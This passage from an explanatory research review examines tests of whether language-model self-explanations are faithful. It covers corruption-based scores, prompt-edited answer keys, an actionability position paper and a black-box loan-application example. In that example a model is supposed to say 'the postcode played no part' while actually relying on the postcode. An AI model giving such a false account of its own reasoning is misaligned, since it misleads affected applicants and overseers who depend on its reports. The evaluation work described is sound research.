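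The preprint also reached a more negative conclusion, that all the tests often failed to beat chance. Gemma's score for the dots on FactCheck was 0.280 in the preprint and 0.893 in the final version, probably because of how the score treats the change in the answer's probability. The final version counts only a fall as a sign of faithfulness, and Zaman and Srivastava note that counting changes in either direction would make a large difference. This choice can apparently determine whether a test ranks as the best or among the worst.

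### Graded scores and noise

The four corruption tests originally recorded only whether the answer changed. Zaman and Srivastava compared this with a graded version that measures how far the answer's probability falls. For Qwen on FactCheck, grading raised the diagnosticity of the dots test from 0.500 to 0.828, and that of the test that cuts the reasoning short from 0.496 to 0.756. Paraphrasing was the main exception. On object counting, grading lowered its diagnosticity from 0.531 to 0.425.

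The yes-or-no versions do badly because they give both explanations the same verdict when removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. In the preprint, where ties earned no credit, the yes-or-no version of the dots test preferred the better explanation in only 0.8% of FactCheck pairs. This is consistent with the argument for the graded counterfactual test, although Siegel and colleagues found that grading added little to that test once it included edits that didn't flip the answer. They scored whole datasets, whereas choosing between two explanations of the same answer depends on small differences.

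Those small differences can also be noise. Gemma's probabilities barely moved in some of the tests, so tiny changes decided which explanation won. The form of the corruption also mattered. The original test replaces every character of the reasoning with three dots, producing a long, unnatural string. Replacing the whole text with a single set of three dots raised Qwen's score on FactCheck to 0.948. Using stars or dollar signs instead of dots made hardly any difference.

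The improvement may simply reflect differences in the model's confidence. With a single set of dots, the model receives the same text after either explanation is removed, so the probability after removal is the same for both. If both explanations lead to the same answer, the test gives a better score to the one that makes the model more confident in it. An explanation that calls Rihanna a lawyer presumably lowers the model's confidence because it contradicts information in the input. The test would then be detecting a contradiction, and might well miss an unfaithful explanation that contradicts nothing.

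### Are edited models a fair answer key?

In the main experiments, "editing" a model means leaving its weights unchanged and adding a sentence to its prompt, such as "Rihanna is a researcher", with an instruction to use the new fact. Zaman and Srivastava chose this method because it is flexible and works better for multi-step reasoning, but it doesn't guarantee that the model relies on the new fact.

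Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by measuring which explanation had the higher probability under the edited model. On FactCheck, this was nearly always the supposedly faithful one. On the analogy task, it was the supposedly faithful one less than half the time, probably because the models had already learned the real capitals. Zaman and Srivastava therefore call the analogy results unreliable, and these include CC-SHAP's best score, 0.939 for Gemma.

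One of their own examples shows how uncertain the key can be. The prompt states that the baseball player Satchel Paige plays hurling, and the question is whether he professionally plays baseball. With the full explanation, the model gives "no" a probability of 0.96. When the explanation is cut off after "Satchel Paige profess", the probability falls to 0.05, even though the statement about hurling is still in the prompt. The broken sentence itself may have disrupted the model's prediction. If not, the planted fact wasn't enough to produce the answer, which depended mostly on the explanation.

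The results for the dots also depend heavily on the set-up. These are Qwen's scores under different conditions:

| Condition | FactCheck | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.682 |
| Yes-or-no version | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.495 |
| One set of dots for the whole text | 0.948 | 0.786 | 0.661 | 0.742 |
| Facts changed in the model's weights | 0.498 | 0.768 | 0.496 | not tested |
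| Explanations written by the model | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.528 | 0.507 |

Changing the weights worked less well than prompting on FactCheck, which may explain the drop to 0.498. But it worked better than prompting on object counting, and the score still fell to chance.

The last row matters most in practice because it covers explanations that Qwen wrote itself, which are the kind users read. On these, the best test did no better than guessing on any task. The main experiment instead uses explanations that Zaman and Srivastava constructed to state the edited fact. They report that the difference between the two kinds of explanation wasn't statistically significant when averaged over tasks, and that Qwen's own explanations often failed to mention the edited fact on two of the tasks. In those cases, the answer key may be wrong, so a low score doesn't clearly show that the test failed. Still, we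 can't assume that the high scores in the main experiment carry over to explanations the model writes itself.

The score for the dots did not consistently rise or fall with model size. In instruction-tuned Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, it was 0.663, 0.942 and 0.903 on object counting, and 0.578, 0.692 and 0.538 on FactCheck.

Edited models are useful for checking whether a test detects a false statement about a known fact, but not for checking whether it detects omissions, such as an explanation that leaves out the applicant's postcode, because both explanations in a pair state a reason and one of them is wrong. With a program whose rule is known, like the toy recommender, we would know for certain which explanations are faithful, but a test that works on such a program may not work on a language model.

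### Should explanations be useful instead?

Herrewijnen and colleagues, in their position paper from July 2026, draw a broader conclusion from such problems. They argue that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations, because the tests rely on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified:

| Assumption | Why it supposedly fails for language models |
|---|---|
| Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way | The same model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt |
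| A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar | Changes that look trivial to people can alter the output |
| Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently | The model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training |

They add that edited inputs can cause a model to refuse to answer, and that text written by another model may contain patterns the tested model can exploit. They also doubt the explanations themselves, because a model has no special access to the process that produced its answer, and asking it for an explanation may change the answer.

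Repeated runs and paraphrase controls can account for random variation and trivial changes. An edit test also doesn't need the assumption about two models, because it compares a model with itself. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend accounting for these sources of error and don't ask researchers to stop testing.

They want researchers to judge explanations by their actionability as well, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They suggest three uses. A language model could translate technical explanations into plain language for non-experts. It could give a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. Several models could argue for different positions to broaden a group's discussion. To evaluate the second use, for example, researchers could measure whether doctors make more accurate decisions with the explanations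 than without them, and how long the doctors take to decide. The paper proposes such experiments but doesn't report any.

Herrewijnen and colleagues describe actionability as a complement to faithfulness and "not a substitute for it", because people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But they also suggest treating explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, and not as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. These positions are hard to combine. A doctor can check an argument for a diagnosis against the patient's test results, and a sound argument is useful even if the model reached its answer in some other way. But advice to earn more is useless to a rejected loan applicant if the model rejected the application because of the postcode. An explanation can therefore be useful without being faithful when someone is making a decision about the world, but not when they are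 trying to understand or change the model's decision.

Better decisions wouldn't be evidence of faithfulness either, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the highlighted punctuation marks shows.

### What a black-box test can refute

Some researchers avoid the dispute by defining faithfulness in terms of behaviour. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, call an explanation faithful if editing the input according to the explanation changes the model's prediction. They trained two old models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B, on explanations that named or edited the single most influential word in a text. They found this word by blanking out each word in turn and measuring how much the prediction's probability fell.

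On a set of tweets, the 13B model's score for naming an important word rose from 0.140 to 0.255, and its score for editing one word to change the prediction rose from 0.303 to 0.595. Training on the correct labels instead brought no such improvement. The gains also carried over between types of explanation, so a model trained only to name words became better at editing them. The explanations became more faithful by Doi and colleagues' definition, though Parcalabescu and Frank would presumably say that they became more consistent.

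The study also shows that a test can easily reject a good explanation. Blanking out the most influential word changed the prediction in only 34% of cases for the 7B model and 30% for the 13B model. These figures are probably close to the best any one-word explanation could achieve. If an explanation claims only that "hate" was the most important word, an unchanged prediction doesn't refute it, because other words may have been enough to keep the label. Herrewijnen and colleagues overlook this when they suggest that an unchanged prediction after masking shows that an explanation is unfaithful.

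To refute an explanation, a tester has to check something that it actually implies. Suppose a language model assesses loan applications and writes, "I rejected this application because of the low income. The postcode played no part." The tester submits three versions 100 times each, with these invented results:

| Version of the application | Rejections |
|---|---|
| Original | 80 of 100 |
| Paraphrased, with the same facts | 78 of 100 |
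| Different postcode, everything else the same | 35 of 100 |

The repeated runs show how much the decision varies by chance, and the paraphrase shows how much it depends on wording. Changing the postcode had a far larger effect than either. Compared with the paraphrase, it lowered the rejection rate by 43 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 31 to 55. The claim that the postcode played no part is therefore false, and the tester could establish this without looking inside the model.

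The result doesn't show that income was irrelevant. If the model had written only "because of the low income", the same experiment would show that the explanation was incomplete, but the stated reason could still be true. If the rejection rate had stayed at 80%, the claim about the postcode would have passed only one test, since the postcode might still matter for an applicant with a different income.
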